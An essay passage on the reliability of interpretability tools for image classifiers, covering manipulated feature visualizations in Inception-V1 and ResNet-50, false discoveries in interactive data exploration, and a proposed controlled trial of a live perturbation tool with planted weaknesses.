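If $k = 100$ and a hypothetical feather photograph has $F = 8$, $D = 1$ and $E = 1$, then $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 8, so the new unit $A$ behaves exactly like the feather unit. During feature visualization, $E$ is 0, which makes $C$ zero and $A$ equal to $D$, so the procedure searches for whatever excites the donut unit.

The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a layer of a ResNet-50, they used a different method to give all 512 units nearly the same feature visualization, with no change in accuracy. For this second method, they added units that stay inactive until the activation is unusually high, which works because synthetic images activate units far more than photographs do.

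Both tricks require someone to alter the network, which Geirhos and colleagues consider rare. Someone auditing a model from a company with something to hide might have to worry about this, but Perturber's designers had no reason to deceive anyone.

Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a good synthetic image of a cat should activate mostly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They report that in unaltered networks, feature visualizations mostly take different paths from photographs. An image can therefore activate the right unit at the end without showing how the network normally activates it. The researchers still consider feature visualizations useful for studying networks, but they prove that such images are guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network.

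### How many discoveries are false

People can also draw false conclusions from an accurate display if they look at enough views. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often this happens with a tool that draws charts from tables of data. The tool doesn't run a neural network, but using it resembles a Perturber session because people change the view by hand, watch for something striking and report it.

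Twenty-eight students who had all taken introductory statistics each explored one set of records about shoppers or sleepers for up to 15 minutes. The researchers called the records a small but representative sample and asked for reliable observations. A program had generated the records from known formulas, so the researchers could check every claim. Zgraggen (2018), in *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, the thesis with the fullest account of the experiment, counts 155 observations. On average, 37.5% of a student's observations were correct. Of the claims that there was a pattern, an average of 74% were false, while claims that there was none were nearly always true.

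Part of this error rate comes from how the researchers built the data. The shopping records had 12 attributes, which makes 66 possible pairs, and the program linked only six of them. Someone who said a random pair was related would have been wrong 91% of the time. Data with more real patterns would probably have produced fewer false claims. Zgraggen warns that the error rate may vary greatly between tools, users and datasets, so we can't assume that 60% of what the experts saw in Perturber was false.

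The results of testing the students' claims carry over better. The researchers turned each observation into a statistical test. When they ran the tests on the records the student had explored, 11% of the claims that passed were still false. On newly generated records, the figure was about 5%, the rate the tests were set to allow.

They also got about 5% from the old records once they counted every comparison a student had made, including the ones that led nowhere. They used video, eye-tracking data and interviews to reconstruct 620 unreported comparisons, four for every reported observation. Zgraggen illustrates why these comparisons matter with a charity worker who compares donors' loyalty across ten years of purely random data. Loyalty looks higher in the tenth year, and testing that year alone gives a p-value of 0.028, meaning that chance would produce a difference this large less than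 3% of the time. The difference is unremarkable after correction for all ten comparisons, which raises the p-value to 0.306.

### One striking scene in twenty

The formula for a random search also applies to a user with a slider. Suppose that two models cope equally well with new backgrounds, but quirks of the scene make one particular model look clearly worse in 5% of scenes. If the scenes are independent, a user who views $n$ of them has a $1 - 0.95^n$ chance of seeing at least one such false alarm.

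| Scenes tried | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Suppose a real weakness would show up in 60% of scenes. A user who tries 20 scenes would almost certainly see it at least once, but if there were no weakness, the user would still see something striking 64% of the time. A report of one striking scene that omits the others therefore multiplies the odds of a real weakness by only 1/0.64, or about 1.6. If the user then picks a new scene at random and the effect appears again, the odds go up by a further factor of 0.60/0.05 = 12.

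Reloading the original scene would add nothing because the result would be identical. The user chose that scene because it looked striking, so it could not have contradicted the hypothesis.

A full record also helps. If the user had noted that only one of the 20 scenes was striking, this would be evidence against the weakness, which should have appeared in about 12. The account of the Perturber sessions does not include such a record. Of the two measurements that followed, only the one on backgrounds used entirely new images.

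In *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016), Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues point out that interactive tools let people test many hypotheses with a few clicks, often without realizing it, and propose that the tools correct for this. In *Odds and insights* (2024), Sarma, Pu and colleagues found that displays of uncertainty can improve people's decisions and lead to fewer false discoveries than making no correction.

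A live perturbation tool could similarly apply the user's latest change to 30 other objects or backgrounds and show how often the effect recurs. Even at 5 frames per second, this would take only six seconds.

### A trial with and without the tool

Neither the Perturber sessions nor the experiments above compared how well experts find a model's weaknesses with and without a live perturbation tool. Labarta and colleagues came fairly close to such a comparison with their sliders for CLIP, but all their participants received the sliders second.

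A better trial would start with networks that have known weaknesses. The organizers could plant these through the training data, for example by showing fire engines only in front of brick walls, or vans only from the left. Before the trial, they would confirm each weakness on thousands of images. Some weaknesses should appear only when two things change at once, and some should involve changes that the display has no slider for.

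Each participant would examine two networks for an hour each, one with the live tool and one in a programming notebook. The notebook would contain ready-made functions for the same objects and changes, so that the two methods differ in how people ask for a change and how soon they see the result. Half the participants would begin with the live tool, and each network would appear equally often with each method. No participant should have helped design the tool. Participants would need practice with both methods, because most experts already know notebooks.

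Participants would record each suspected weakness in a fixed format, giving the kind of object, the change, the expected error and their confidence. Someone who doesn't know which method produced a claim would then test it on new objects and on photographs. The software would log every scene, including the uninteresting ones.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that people find one more planted weakness with the live tool on average ($d = 1$), and that this difference varies between people with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs roughly

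$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2 = (2.8 \times 1.5)^2 \approx 18$$

people, or about 20 with an allowance for the small sample. That is four times as many as took part in the Perturber sessions, but AdvEx's evaluation involved almost that many if one adds the specialists to the students. A third condition with live predictions and no neuron displays would show whether the internal views help people find weaknesses. It would require more participants or longer sessions.

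The organizers should count false alarms as well as discoveries. Suppose the average participant reports ten weaknesses with the live tool, four of them real, and five with the notebook, three of them real. Participants then find one more real weakness with the live tool, on average, but also report four more false alarms. A team that can test each claim automatically would accept that tradeoff, but a team that has to photograph physical objects to check each one might prefer the notebook.
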